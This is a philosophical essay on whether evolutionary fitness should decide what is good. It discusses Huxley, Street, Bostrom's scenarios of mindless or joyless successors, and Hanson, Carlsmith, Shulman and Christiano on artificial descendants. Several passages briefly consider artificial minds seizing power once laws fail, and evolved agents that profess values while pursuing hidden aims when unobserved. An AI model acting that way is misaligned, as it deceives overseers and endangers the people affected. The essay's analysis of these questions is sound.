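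Julian Huxley based his ethics on the direction of evolution, not on fitness. *Science and Ethics* quotes a definition of progress as the capacity to reach a higher degree of organisation "without closing the door to a further advance". For Huxley, it is therefore right to realise new possibilities in evolution, especially those that people value for their own sake, and the facts of evolutionary direction are the final check on what we call right and wrong. A decade later he still defended what he called a morality of evolutionary direction. The Spectator (1953) quoted his rule that "anything which permits or promotes open development is right", and its reviewer thought the argument open to worse objections than John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism.

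Huxley had thought this way since his youth. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, reproduces a 1917 graph in which Huxley plotted evolution with time and progress as the variables, as if progress could be measured. Huxley later wrote that humanity's destiny was to be the agent of further evolution, including its own transformation.

The Gifford lecturer replied that evolution has hundreds of trends. Many species have gone extinct, and the lecturer asked why we should not aim at extinction too, or imitate insects, which reached a stable form long before humans appeared and will probably outlast them. Anyone who rejects the insects because they have stopped evolving must already prefer change to stability. The lecturer also saw no reason to look only at life on Earth. On one theory the universe began with an explosion and is running down, but nobody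 concludes that we ought to explode and then run down. Even if evolution did have a single direction, joining the winning side might be prudent without being moral.

Huxley could answer that he proposed following only the trend that keeps possibilities open. That is a fair reply, and people may have good reasons to want open possibilities. But he would have to choose that trend before he could draw any guidance from the facts of evolution, so he could no longer claim that those facts guarantee his ethics. His phrase about possibilities that people value for their own sake also relies on the value-relative standard, which is his only way to exclude new possibilities such as a new method of torture.

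People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same history. According to Ruse's *Science and Values* (2012), the biologist E. O. Wilson believed in evolutionary progress because it led to humankind, and took this as a reason to preserve the human species. Effective accelerationists, covered in a later section, appeal to evolution to welcome minds that might replace humans.

### A plague that kills every mammal

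In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a counterexample to the idea that fitter agents deserve the world's resources because they are fitter. If a plague killed all mammals, the pathogen would have proved fitter, but its victory would not be a good thing. Bostrom doubts that many people would defend the idea openly, but suspects that some hold a vaguer version, such as deference to the natural order.

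As the crushed seed showed, outlasting something doesn't prove greater fitness, and a germ that kills its only hosts soon dies out itself. So suppose that this germ can also live in soil and would overwhelm mammals every time the contest was repeated, which only makes the outcome worse.

A defender of fitness might restrict the premise to intelligent beings, so that bacteria no longer count. The defender would then have to explain why intelligence matters. If it matters because intelligent beings can be happy, love one another or understand the world, then those capacities make the successors better, not their fitness.

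Fitness could still be a useful sign of goodness. Evolution has led from simple cells to creatures with minds, language and reason, and one might expect it to go on producing more of what we value. Bostrom calls this the Panglossian view. He objects first that the past progress may have been luck. Suppose life on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose died out before producing anyone who could wonder about its history. Observers on the remaining planets would still find a long climb towards intelligence in their past, because only such a climb produces observers. We should therefore expect to find one in Earth's past whether such climbs are common or rare. His second objection is that even if the climb was nearly inevitable, it might not continue. A later section discusses the ways he suggests it could end.

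### Why trust values that selection shaped?

A determined defender of fitness could also accept the plague's victory as an improvement. The defender could say that mammals are horrified by the plague because selection made them care about their own survival and their young, and ask why that horror should count for anything.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, developed a precise version of this worry. She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. She starts from the premise that evolution has greatly influenced what people value, and asks realists how that influence relates to the independent truths they believe in.

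If there is no relation, selection has shaped our values without regard to the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by a remarkable coincidence. If our ancestors had lived like the black widow spiders in McShea's example, we might find it obvious that we should eat our mates.

Realists could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who saw the truth about value. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one is better. For example, ancestors who felt that parents should care for their children left more surviving children than those who did not, which explains why the conviction is common whether or not it is true. Adding that those ancestors had detected an independent moral truth does not improve the explanation.

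Street thinks that realism is false and that what is valuable depends in some way on what creatures value, but she does not conclude that nothing matters. She argues that antirealists of this kind can accept that many non-rational causes shaped their values and still hold that some of their judgements about value are true. On this view, caring for children is good because of what people care about, and selection helps to explain how they came to care. The drawback is that creatures with thoroughly different values might be equally correct about what is good for creatures like themselves.

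Realists have several replies. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the view that moral attitudes track moral facts, arguing that the three main objections to it fail. Such tracking is not hard to imagine for some moral facts. If fairness is partly a matter of what lets people cooperate without resentment, noticing what is fair could have been useful. It is harder to see how tracking would work for a truth that had no bearing on anyone's survival, such as the badness of suffering in some distant species.

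Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, divides the problem into cases according to whether a normative claim, such as that pleasure is usually good, is true. If it is true, selection has led us to many correct beliefs by making us value what we enjoy, without anyone having to detect moral truths. If it is false, many of our values are mistaken, and a realist can admit that selection led us astray. Skarsaune concludes that, either way, the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge. Even if that is right, we still don't know which case we are in.

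*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout from a Harvard philosophy course, sets out another reply, that Street's argument would prove too much. Selection also shaped our judgements about what we have reason to believe, so if the argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it should also defeat realism about reasons for belief. What the evidence supports would then depend on our attitudes, which many people find absurd. Someone who does not can accept that result and keep Street's argument.

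Who counts as a realist is also disputed. Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, two of the best-known realists, hold that the badness of pain does not depend on our beliefs or judgements about it. They do not hold that pain would be bad even if nobody minded it. Its badness can still depend on an unreflective dislike of pain, because such a dislike is neither a belief nor a judgement.

Even if Street is right that value depends on what people value, fitness is a poor measure of it, because few people care about fitness for its own sake. As Bostrom observes, a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to donate as much sperm as he could to sperm banks, but most men don't do this.

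Suppose instead that there are independent truths about value and that selection has left us unable to see them. Then we do not know what is good, so we do not know that fitness is good. Street compares selection to a wind that pushes a boat bound for Bermuda. Sailors who learn that the wind has been steering should doubt that the island ahead is Bermuda, but they have no reason to decide that Bermuda is wherever the wind takes them. "Whatever is fitter is better" is itself a value judgement made by creatures with evolved brains, and selection would produce approval of survival whether or not that attitude was correct.

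The argument could still lead people to drop particular values. Someone might decide to ignore their distrust of strangers because they see it as a leftover from ancestral feuds, but they would have to rely on other values, such as fairness, to do so. The values of successors that had outcompeted humanity would have a similar history, so the same doubt would apply to those values. There may be other reasons to take the successors' side, such as those Robin Hanson gives.

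## Robin Hanson's argument for siding with descendants over present values

The economist Robin Hanson bases his argument on what people already want, not on a claim that "good" means "fit". He argues that if people look hard at where their wants came from, they may conclude that they most want to win at natural selection. If he is right, we can reach the fitness-relative standard from our own values, without deriving an "ought" from biology.

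Hanson makes the argument in a blog post, *Which Of Your Origins Are You?* (2023). He argues that people take most of their values from the culture around them and mix in their temperament, their experiences and perhaps some thought. These values work well enough in situations people are likely to meet, but they cover very few of the situations people could conceivably meet. Asked to choose between two random possible worlds, people would react mostly to surface features. This limitation hardly matters in everyday life, but it becomes a problem when judging a future full of uploaded minds. Hanson thinks most futurists project the values of their own time and place onto such futures and ignore the accidents of history that produced those values.

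### Which influences are errors

To do better, people can look for a pattern in what they have chosen and approved of, and extend it to new cases. Hanson compares this to fitting a curve to data. A smooth curve misses some of the points, and whoever draws it treats the misses as errors. For example, a woman may notice that she gives more to beggars on sunny days. If she decides the weather should make no difference, she is treating its influence on her as an error.

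We could call none of the influences on us errors, in which case the woman would embrace even the effect of the weather as part of who she is. Or we could reject everything about ourselves that will not help our descendants do well under selection in the long run. On this view, genes and culture shaped us by trial and error to succeed under selection, and we should drop any trait that no longer helps.

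Most people fall somewhere in between. They keep their love of music whether or not it still helps anyone reproduce, but they would happily lose their craving for sugar. Hanson cannot find a principle for deciding which influences to keep. In ordinary life people can copy those around them, but people who share a culture may extend its values to strange futures in different ways. They could also join a community that specialises in such questions and agree with its most prestigious members, but Hanson thinks this would win them acceptance and be a poor guide to what they really value. Since he finds it "hard to swallow" that every influence is worth keeping, he feels pushed towards seeing his core self as trying to win the game of natural selection. He admits that this may feel awkward, and asks what other principled options there are.

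The argument works by elimination, so it has to rule out the middle positions, and the lack of a sharp line doesn't rule them out. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but some people are clearly bald. We can also sort influences without a general formula, by learning where an attitude came from and seeing whether we still hold it. A judge who learns that selection gave her a love for her children will normally go on loving them. If she learns that she gives harsher sentences when she is hungry, she will normally want to correct for it. Some cases will be hard, and people will sort them differently, but she has a reason to distinguish these two influences that has nothing to do with winning.

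Hanson could answer that reflection is unreliable for futures unlike anything we know, and for some questions it probably is. But few people need a theory to prefer a galaxy full of happy minds to one full of tortured minds.

A commenter on the post doubted there was anything to discover. Someone can consistently say that their values are an accident of their biology, time and place, and still apply them unchanged to very different futures. Unless some moral facts are independent of minds, the commenter thought, whether to do so is a choice, like whether to eat a piece of cake. Learning about our origins may or may not change what we want.

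Curve fitting also counts against Hanson's conclusion. A good curve is simple and passes close to most of the points. "Leave as many descendants as possible" is about as simple as a value can be, but it fits human choices badly, as Bostrom's example of the sperm banks showed. Anyone who adopted it would have to treat much of their life as error, including most of what they do for friends, for strangers and for fun.

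### Descendants of what kind?

Another reader tested the conclusion with two imagined futures. In one, your descendants have become small, mouse-like rodents without human intelligence, and aliens who are fond of them spread them across the galaxy and keep them from dying out for millions of years. In the other, your descendants are intelligent people who also last for millions of years, but there are far fewer of them and the aliens confine them to Earth. The rodents are much more successful by the standard of natural selection, but the reader expected Hanson to prefer the people.

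Hanson often warns that people who neglect reproduction will leave nobody to carry on what they care about. That doesn't happen in this example, because both lines survive and the people on Earth do carry it on. Hanson could dismiss our preference for them as one more error, but then he would be discarding one of the firmest data points that the curve was supposed to fit. He could also say that animals who depend on the goodwill of aliens have poor prospects, which would be a sensible worry about real rodents but changes the example.

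A reader of a later post, *More On Evolved Values*, raised a similar objection by imagining a million children who were mindless frogs. The reader argued that you can't count them as a success without some idea of what you were trying to reproduce.

Hanson doesn't think genes alone can settle this, because he thinks selection acts on culture too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* explains that selection requires offspring to resemble their parents, but that this resemblance can come from learning as well as genes. People also learn from peers and authority figures, so a person's genes and ideas can spread to different degrees. A childless monk, for example, may write a prayer that millions of families recite.

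In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson deals with such cases by counting whole packages of genes and culture. Someone who makes the colour purple more popular may still be losing if the other genes and culture that lead them to promote it are reproducing more slowly than their rivals. Once purple's promoters dwindle, purple will decline too.

This rule is awkward for Hanson's view of artificial minds. He counts them as our descendants because he expects them to inherit human humour, stories, law, markets and much else. But if artificial minds multiplied while people died out, one part of the human package would spread as another disappeared. Unlike purple, the culture might not decline afterwards, since the new minds could keep it going without people. Hanson also allows us to drop parts of the package that hold back the rest, such as genetic diseases, but someone would still have to decide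 whether the human body is one of those parts or belongs to the core of what we are. That decision requires a principle for choosing which parts of ourselves to keep, and Hanson turned to natural selection because he could not find one.

### What evolved descendants would want

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson also predicts that with enough further evolution our descendants will know that they "simply value more descendants". He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. He reasons that selection has given people a tangle of habits and desires that led their ancestors to leave many descendants in the places where they lived. When conditions change, those desires may no longer have that effect. A creature that simply wanted more descendants, and knew it, could work out how to get them in each new environment.

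He thinks it holds for biological and artificial descendants alike, and under almost any form of society. If mobs punish people who break their norms, selection will favour people who please the mob. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour people who gain influence over the government. The only alternative he sees is to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which would take a strong government over the whole civilisation. He thinks the drawbacks are too great, because such a civilisation might slowly decay, and it would eventually meet aliens who had never stopped expanding.

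In *More On Evolved Values*, Hanson partly changed his mind and concluded that evolved values might look less foreign to us than he had thought. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, who tries to make a good impression but doesn't set policy. An evolved creature might unconsciously aim only at long-term influence while consciously professing quite different values. Professed values show which coalition a creature belongs to, so creatures in different coalitions would profess different ones.

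This is reassuring only if the professed values affect behaviour. Hanson thinks they must affect it when others can watch closely, because a wide gap between words and deeds invites accusations of hypocrisy. When nobody is watching, such a creature would be generous only if that served its hidden aim.

### Would human descendants share our values?

Many people fear that artificial minds will have values very different from ours. Hanson answers that our human descendants will too. He makes three assumptions:

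- Human cultures can vary enormously, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
- Cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at a pace that roughly follows technological and economic change.
- Technological and economic change will become more than fifty times faster within the next century or so.

At fifty times today's pace, a decade would bring five centuries of change. People could live to see descendants whose values were as foreign to them as a medieval peasant's are to us, and those descendants would have the power in any conflict. In a May 2023 post, "To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI", Hanson asked readers to picture a future in which humanity has permanently prevented any AI that might take control. If human values would drift far from ours even in that future, strange values in artificial descendants would not be a loss specific to AI.

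Hanson grants that a single AI that suddenly took over would bring faster change and be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. But he thinks such a takeover is implausible, and he doubts it matters much whether our descendants are made of flesh or "metal and math".

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Robin Hanson's argument and replies to it. In Carlsmith's account, people fear artificial minds more than future humans because they expect artificial minds to be more likely to kill people and seize property, and more likely to want a future that contains almost nothing of value. Hanson rejects both expectations and concludes that the extra fear is a bias in favour of one's own group, which he calls "othering" the AIs.

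Hanson expects artificial minds to resemble us because their makers will design them for roles that humans now fill, and because laws and incentives will restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith objects that an artificial mind could do a human job without having human values, and that laws that protect people may fail once artificial minds have most of the hard power.

A reader defended Hanson by pointing out that artificial minds need not form a single bloc. Clever people could band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't see themselves as a group. This is a good reason to doubt scenarios in which every AI joins the same plot. But people could also lose out to artificial minds that compete with one another, just as wild animals lose their land to competing farmers.

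Carlsmith takes the claim about human drift more seriously. He suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be, on reflection, by our values. But he supposes for the sake of argument that future humans will be like "paperclippers", the standard example of minds that care only about making paperclips. If we would find their world worthless even after fully understanding it, Hanson's comparison would give anyone who wants the future to have value a reason to guide human values too, without weakening the reason to guide artificial ones.

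Hanson points out that we are glad the Greeks did not force their values on us. Carlsmith replies that almost any creature is glad to have the values it has. If we brought about a future full of beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad we hadn't interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad they hadn't forced their values on us. Aristotle defended slavery, but if we could have persuaded him that it was wrong, he would have been mistaken, by his own standards, to stop later generations from abolishing it. Hanson can't rely on this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed.

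Carlsmith says that guiding the values of future people, though it may sound tyrannical, need not mean fixing today's opinions for ever, since we can leave room for changes we would endorse on reflection. It need not mean brainwashing either. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips, and you divert it to a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties. You have not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about this kind of control, and thinks people who worry about artificial minds should feel uneasy too.

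There is also some reason to doubt that human and artificial values would drift equally far. Hanson found that most people who replied to him on Twitter feared artificial minds more than future humans, because they assumed that the humans would share more of our values. He complained that they could hardly explain why. One explanation, in line with McShea's account of human nature, is that human children inherit roughly the same emotions whatever their culture. Artificial minds would lack these emotions unless someone built them in or the minds learned them from human examples. The inherited emotions might not stay the same forever, since people may one day rewrite their own genes, but they should slow the drift of human values until then.

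### Cultural drift

Hanson used to treat changing values mainly as something people should learn to accept. Since about 2024 he has argued that cultural change is now doing serious damage. He starts from the premise that humans owe their success to copying one another, and that selection has kept the copied behaviour useful. If a society's norms left it hungry or weak, its neighbours soon replaced it.

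*Our Big Oops* compares this process to keeping a car on the road, which depends on the car's speed, the sharpness of the bends and the driver's reaction time. Similarly, cultures stay adaptive only if there is enough variety and selection among them to keep up with changes in their surroundings and changes that arise within them.

A simple model shows why the balance matters. Suppose a norm, such as the usual age of marriage, shifts at random by about one unit each generation. If selection also removes half the distance between the norm and its most adaptive value each generation, the norm will typically be about 1.2 units from that value. If selection removes only 1 per cent of the distance, it will eventually be about 7 units off. Without any selection, it will be about 10 units off after a hundred generations and will keep drifting.

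Hanson thinks that all four conditions have become worse over the last three hundred years.

| Condition | Three centuries ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, merging into one worldwide elite culture |
| Selection | War, famine and disease often destroyed cultures | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in fertility do most of the selecting |
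| Change in surroundings | Population doubled about every thousand years | The world economy doubles in less than twenty years |
| Change from within | Peasants were reluctant to change | People admire activists who push for large changes |

Hanson is not worried about technologies and business methods, because firms can easily try different ones and competition still weeds out the bad ones. He worries about norms that individuals can't easily change by themselves, which he compares to the features that define a species. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of one of his talks, gives the premise behind this comparison, which is that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. If the whole world shares one set of norms, selection between cultures has no differences to act on.

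Some of the drift he describes is random, but some has a direction. Farming societies pushed people away from habits that came naturally to their foraging ancestors, and now that this pressure has eased, people may be returning to those habits. Hanson sees this in more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and in less war, religion, self-control and childbearing. This idea weakens his comparison between human and artificial descendants, because it implies that human values would tend to return towards an inherited nature when selection relaxes.

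Hanson's main evidence for maladaptive drift is low fertility. He also cites mental illness, drug addiction, excessive regulation and overspending on education and medicine, but with less confidence. If present trends continued, world population and the economy would peak and then shrink, and innovation would stop. Small, insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox Haredim, have been doubling about every twenty years. A group of 300,000 people that kept growing at that rate for three centuries would number almost ten billion. When a reader objected to such a long extrapolation, Hanson agreed that it was naive and said he did not think it very likely, only more likely than any other specific scenario.

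Low fertility may not be drift in the biologist's sense, which is change without selection. People learn from teachers, celebrities and friends as well as from parents, so an idea can spread through converts even if the people who hold it have few children. A culture that encourages people to spend their twenties studying and building careers may gain more young people from large families than it loses through its own low birth rate. Selection would then favour the culture's ideas but not the people who hold them. Hanson answered the purple example by saying that such an idea must decline when its carriers do. But the idea could last a long time if the children of fertile groups kept adopting it, which is why he expects only very insular groups to escape it.

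*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after an interview with Hanson, accepts that our culture is badly maladapted but doubts the forecast of collapse. Hanson's claim about innovation relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who says its results are "not a forecast". Rob Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution, think innovation depends much less on population size now that universities and laboratories organise it. Hanson accepts that cheap, human-level AI could keep innovation going but doubts it will arrive in the fifty to a hundred years he thinks remain. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* found this pessimistic, and AI progress since then makes it look more so.

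Faster innovation would not by itself make norms adaptive, and the remedies Hanson considers are unpleasant. Splitting the world into many small, insular cultures would restore variety but slow innovation. More war, poverty and disease would restore selection "at obviously severe costs". Artificial minds could add selection pressure, but only if they were free to develop their own cultures. When Hanson calls the costs severe, he is judging by what people value, since war and disease are not a loss by the fitness-relative standard if the survivors end up fitter.

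### Can values be maladaptive?

Calling a value "maladaptive" judges it by fitness, which may have nothing to do with the value. Someone who wants a quiet life with one child has maladaptive values because people like her will become rarer, but that is a criticism only if she wanted people like her to become more common.

Hanson replies that "maladaptive lineages go away". If you want your descendants to achieve anything in the distant future, they have to exist then. He gives the example of altruists who build bridges for everyone even though this harms their own families. Their generosity may produce more bridges at first but leave fewer people in later generations who want to build them.

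An invented example shows when Hanson is right. Suppose 1,000 people love building bridges. If each person builds one, they neglect their families so much that every generation is a tenth smaller than the last. If they build half as many, their numbers hold steady. The all-out builders finish twice as many bridges in the first generation, but their total can never exceed 10,000. By the seventeenth generation, the restrained builders have pulled ahead, with 8,500 bridges to 8,332.

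So people who care about the distant future have a reason to care about leaving successors. But in this example the successors matter because of the bridges. If the group stopped building and put all its effort into having children, it would do even better by the fitness-relative standard but would defeat its own purpose. Hanson's reply supports being fit enough to last, which may fall far short of being as fit as possible. It also gives people no reason to care about leaving successors if their hopes don't depend on a lineage, as with a scientist who wants to make one discovery, or if they care only about the next few decades.

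*Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests that the argument may be circular. It says we should act to save what our culture holds sacred, because a maladapted culture will give way to a better adapted one, but the wish to protect sacred things from selection is what made our culture maladapted. The argument is no longer circular if we treat the problem as a trade-off, in which a culture gives up some of its values so that others can survive. People can learn from selection which bargains would last, but they have to decide for themselves which values are worth saving.

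Hanson seems to make such a choice himself. In the interview he said that his sacred value, the search for truth, would probably not survive a decline in innovation and a return to a world where most people live near subsistence. If his core self wanted only to win at natural selection, he would call truth-seeking an error once it stopped helping anyone win, and he would have no reason to regret its loss.

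### Hanson's posts of autumn 2026

Hanson was still writing about artificial descendants and cultural drift in September and October 2026. "Don't Other AIs", from 25 September, returns to the charge Carlsmith had answered. It opens with a description of how humans usually "other" outsiders, which Hanson had the chatbot Grok 4.6 write.

Most of the other posts concern morality and drift. "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift", from 29 September, begins with the ancient world's respect for tradition and wariness of most kinds of change. In "Directed Culture Trials", from 15 October, Hanson warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find a way to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation". *Our Big Oops* had listed fragmentation as a possible remedy.

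A day later he published "Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality". He begins by granting that individuals often have good reasons to hold delusions, such as astrology or a belief in their own destiny, but as the title indicates, he prefers evolved morality to the ordinary kind. By his account of drift, selection last strongly shaped norms about three centuries ago, so the moralities of that period are strong candidates for the evolved ones. Many of them accepted slavery. Abolitionists pushed for a large cultural change, like the activists Hanson blames for drift. He could argue that abolition was adaptive because free societies outcompeted slave-owning ones, but then slavery would have been right if the slave-owning societies had won.

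## How selection could remove what people value

Letting the winners of evolutionary competition decide what is right would be easier to accept if they were sure to enjoy their lives. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes possible winners that enjoy nothing and others that have no experiences at all. He argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence that such beings won't take over, even if life keeps becoming more complex and intelligent, though he doesn't predict that they will.

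### Why past improvement is weak evidence

As Bostrom's first objection to the Panglossian view showed, any observers would find that they had evolved from simpler life, however rarely evolution produces observers. So the usual reason for confidence in evolution, that it has already led from simple cells to people, doesn't show that such progress is common. Details such as how long each step took might still help to show how rare it is.

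The same objection does not apply to recent history, because people in 1700 could already wonder about their origins and could have gone on wondering if incomes had never risen. The longer and richer lives of the last three centuries therefore need another explanation, and Bostrom thinks this period is unusual. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. The economy has grown faster because people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, and because children take many years to grow up.

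Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because inherited desires no longer lead people to have as many children as they could. If technology and society stayed as they are, he would expect selection to end the disequilibrium eventually, perhaps by favoring people who directly desire descendants, as Hanson predicts, or who strongly dislike contraception. Culture could end it sooner. He cites the Hutterites, a Christian sect opposed to birth control, whose women had nine children on average.

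Uploaded minds could close the gap almost at once, because a copy of an adult is already an adult. If an upload and its copies doubled in number every week, there would be about 4.5 quadrillion of them after a year, provided someone could build the computers. No economy could keep pace, because even a civilisation that spread in every direction at the speed of light would eventually gain resources more slowly than a population that kept doubling. Unless something limited copying, average income would fall until most minds could barely afford to run. Time spent on music or friendship would then leave a mind less time to earn the money for another copy.

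### Mindless workers and joyless ones

In the scenario that Bostrom calls the Mindless Outsourcers, engineers learn to divide uploaded minds into modules and to connect modules from different minds. An upload no longer needs to know arithmetic if it can rent a better arithmetic module for its accounts. It can also hire modules to put its thoughts into words, and eventually to make its decisions. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves lose ground to those that outsource. In the end, the economy could be rich and ingenious, but there may be nothing conscious left to benefit from it.

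In a laboratory experiment in the 1960s, selection removed genes that were no longer needed. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus into a solution that supplied the enzyme and raw materials for copying it. The RNA no longer had to infect anything, so strands that lost the genes for infection were copied faster. After many rounds, a much shorter strand, now known as Spiegelman's monster, had taken over. In *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), Kaj Sotala expects a similar process in people. As technology loosens the limits on our bodies and minds, it could tempt people to drop whatever those limits had made necessary, and anyone who refused might lose out to someone who didn't.

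The workers in Bostrom's other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, are still conscious, but they have given up humour, love, games, art and everything else people enjoy for its own sake. They work without a break at repetitive tasks that slightly raise some measure of output.

Neither scenario is inevitable. Minds roughly like ours might be the most efficient units, if a mathematics module works well only with a language module made to fit it. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no strong reason to expect it. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy their parts or swap them with other brains.

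Art and play might also survive as advertising. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a display that only a fit bird can sustain, and a good joke or a lavish party may show off qualities that are hard to observe directly. Bostrom doubts that art and play will survive this way. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need to do. Uploads could also prove their qualities more easily by letting an auditor inspect them, much as a bank would rather see an applicant's accounts than an expensive watch. And an extravagant display need not be worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by destroying great quantities of wealth in public.

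### How fast a small disadvantage adds up

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for those that stay conscious and keep up activities they value for their own sake. Suppose they start with 99.9 per cent of all resources, and rivals without these traits hold the other 0.1 per cent. The eudaemonic agents spend part of their income on enjoying life, so their resources grow one percentage point a year more slowly. With continuous growth, the ratio of their resources to their rivals' after t years is

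999 × e^(−0.01t)

This ratio falls to 1 when t equals 100 × ln 999, which is about 690 years. After about another 690 years, it is 1 to 999, the reverse of the starting ratio.

| Years | Eudaemonic share of resources |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 250 | 98.8% |
| 500 | 87% |
| 690 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 4.3% |
| 1,380 | 0.1% |

Hardly anyone would notice for the first 250 years. The size of the growth gap matters much more than the starting shares. If the gap were a tenth of a percentage point, the eudaemonic agents would keep their majority for about 6,900 years. If the gap stayed at one percentage point but the rivals started with a thousandth of the resources assumed above, the majority would last only about 1,380 years.

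The eudaemonic agents need not become poorer. If they grow by 2 per cent a year and their rivals by 3 per cent, they will have about a million times their original resources by the time the two groups' shares are equal. Bostrom therefore distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". The eudaemonic agents might lose what they own and die out, as a less fit species usually does, or they might live on undisturbed with an ever smaller share. He thinks a smaller share would be a disaster too, because their rivals would use up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who wanted only a secure place for people like us might accept a smaller share. But growth can't continue for ever, and once everything has an owner, the eudaemonic agents will own less as their share shrinks.

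The calculation assumes that valued traits are a lasting disadvantage, that agents pass their traits on reliably, and that nobody interferes with the competition. It also treats the fitness gap as constant, although a type's fitness often depends on how common it is.

### Does caring about other things have to be costly?

Some valued traits may help their owners to compete. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a December 2025 talk by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, considers how human values might survive among many competing AIs. A reader of the talk took parts of it to suggest that competition might itself favour friendship, love, play and curiosity, and disagreed. The reader cited a theory, associated with the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that treats art and science as ways of compressing what we perceive. A mind that wanted only to compress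 its perceptions could do better than art and science by building machines that encrypt endless strings of zeros and then reveal the key. The strings would look random until the mind received the key, and it could then compress them to almost nothing.

The example shows why being useful to people isn't enough to preserve curiosity or affection. Competition might favour some curiosity and some cooperation, but only in whatever form gave the greatest advantage. Consciousness could be an exception if any sufficiently intelligent mind that can model itself would be conscious, which Carlsmith considers an open question in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025). The next section discusses what else a mind might need for its life to have value.

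Even if valued traits don't help competitors, they may hinder them very little. They would seem to hinder most in a race where only speed matters, such as a race to settle the stars. Hanson (1998) modelled such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Small ships called seeds land at "oases" such as stars, grow colonies and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so the first seed to arrive gets it. Colonists differ in their aims, and the race lasts long enough for the fastest to make up the front.

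At the front, an average of only one of the seeds launched from each oasis survives to found a new colony. If more survived, some colonists could advance faster by launching earlier or flying further and accepting heavier losses. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front, and this would continue until the average fell to one. Tough seeds would be extremely valuable. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a journey, and the danger is the same for every mile, then a seed that gets twice as far on average before being destroyed has one chance in a million of surviving the same journey.

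Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. His colonists would pass over anything that couldn't support rapid growth, leaving a great deal of matter behind. If those who fell behind kept their ancestors' preferences, they would hurry after the front rather than build lasting civilisations on what was left. But Hanson says he has hardly considered slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who might use the leftovers. *Space races* points out that the model also relies on short hops between oases, which give selection many generations to act, whereas settlers who crossed very long distances at a time would go through only a few.

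Carl Shulman, who has written on the long-term future, argues that good values would be almost no handicap even in a race like Hanson's. He imagines Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with rich and happy lives, competing against Locusts, who want only to expand. The Eudaimonians can behave like the Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start creating happy lives. Their ships must carry vast amounts of data anyway, so instructions for what to do after the race might add only a billionth to the data and slow the ships by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

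Selection at the front can act only on what colonists do there, so it barely affects an instruction that takes effect after the race. In the earlier calculation, the eudaemonic agents would keep a majority for some 230 trillion years if their growth rate of 3 per cent were reduced by a trillionth. Shulman's argument does need the race to end, because in an endless universe even the smallest advantage in speed would eventually let the Locusts surround their rivals. But the expansion of the universe puts all except the nearer galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race would end.

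His argument works for values that can be fulfilled later. The Eudaimonians may have to live like Locusts for billions of years, and if they then need all their resources to defend what they have won, the happy lives may never begin. Anyone who also cares how the colonists live in the meantime, or whether they exploit others to get ahead, will have to accept a disadvantage in the race.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues more generally that whatever agents want for the distant future, they have reason to survive and gather resources first. An agent that wants a happy universe can therefore copy the strategy of one that wants a universe full of paperclips, then use the resources differently. Christiano concludes that selection favours patience, since agents that care most about the distant future will invest the most in influencing it. He thinks history hasn't followed this pattern because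 animals and people seldom plan backwards from distant goals. He expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present, though a patient agent could equally want paperclips.

Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he credits to Christiano, and lists ways it could fail. Agents that refuse to lie or steal can't copy strategies that depend on either. Agents that want to protect fragile human bodies have a weakness that their rivals lack. Agents that don't mind what their successors value don't have to spend resources keeping those values stable.

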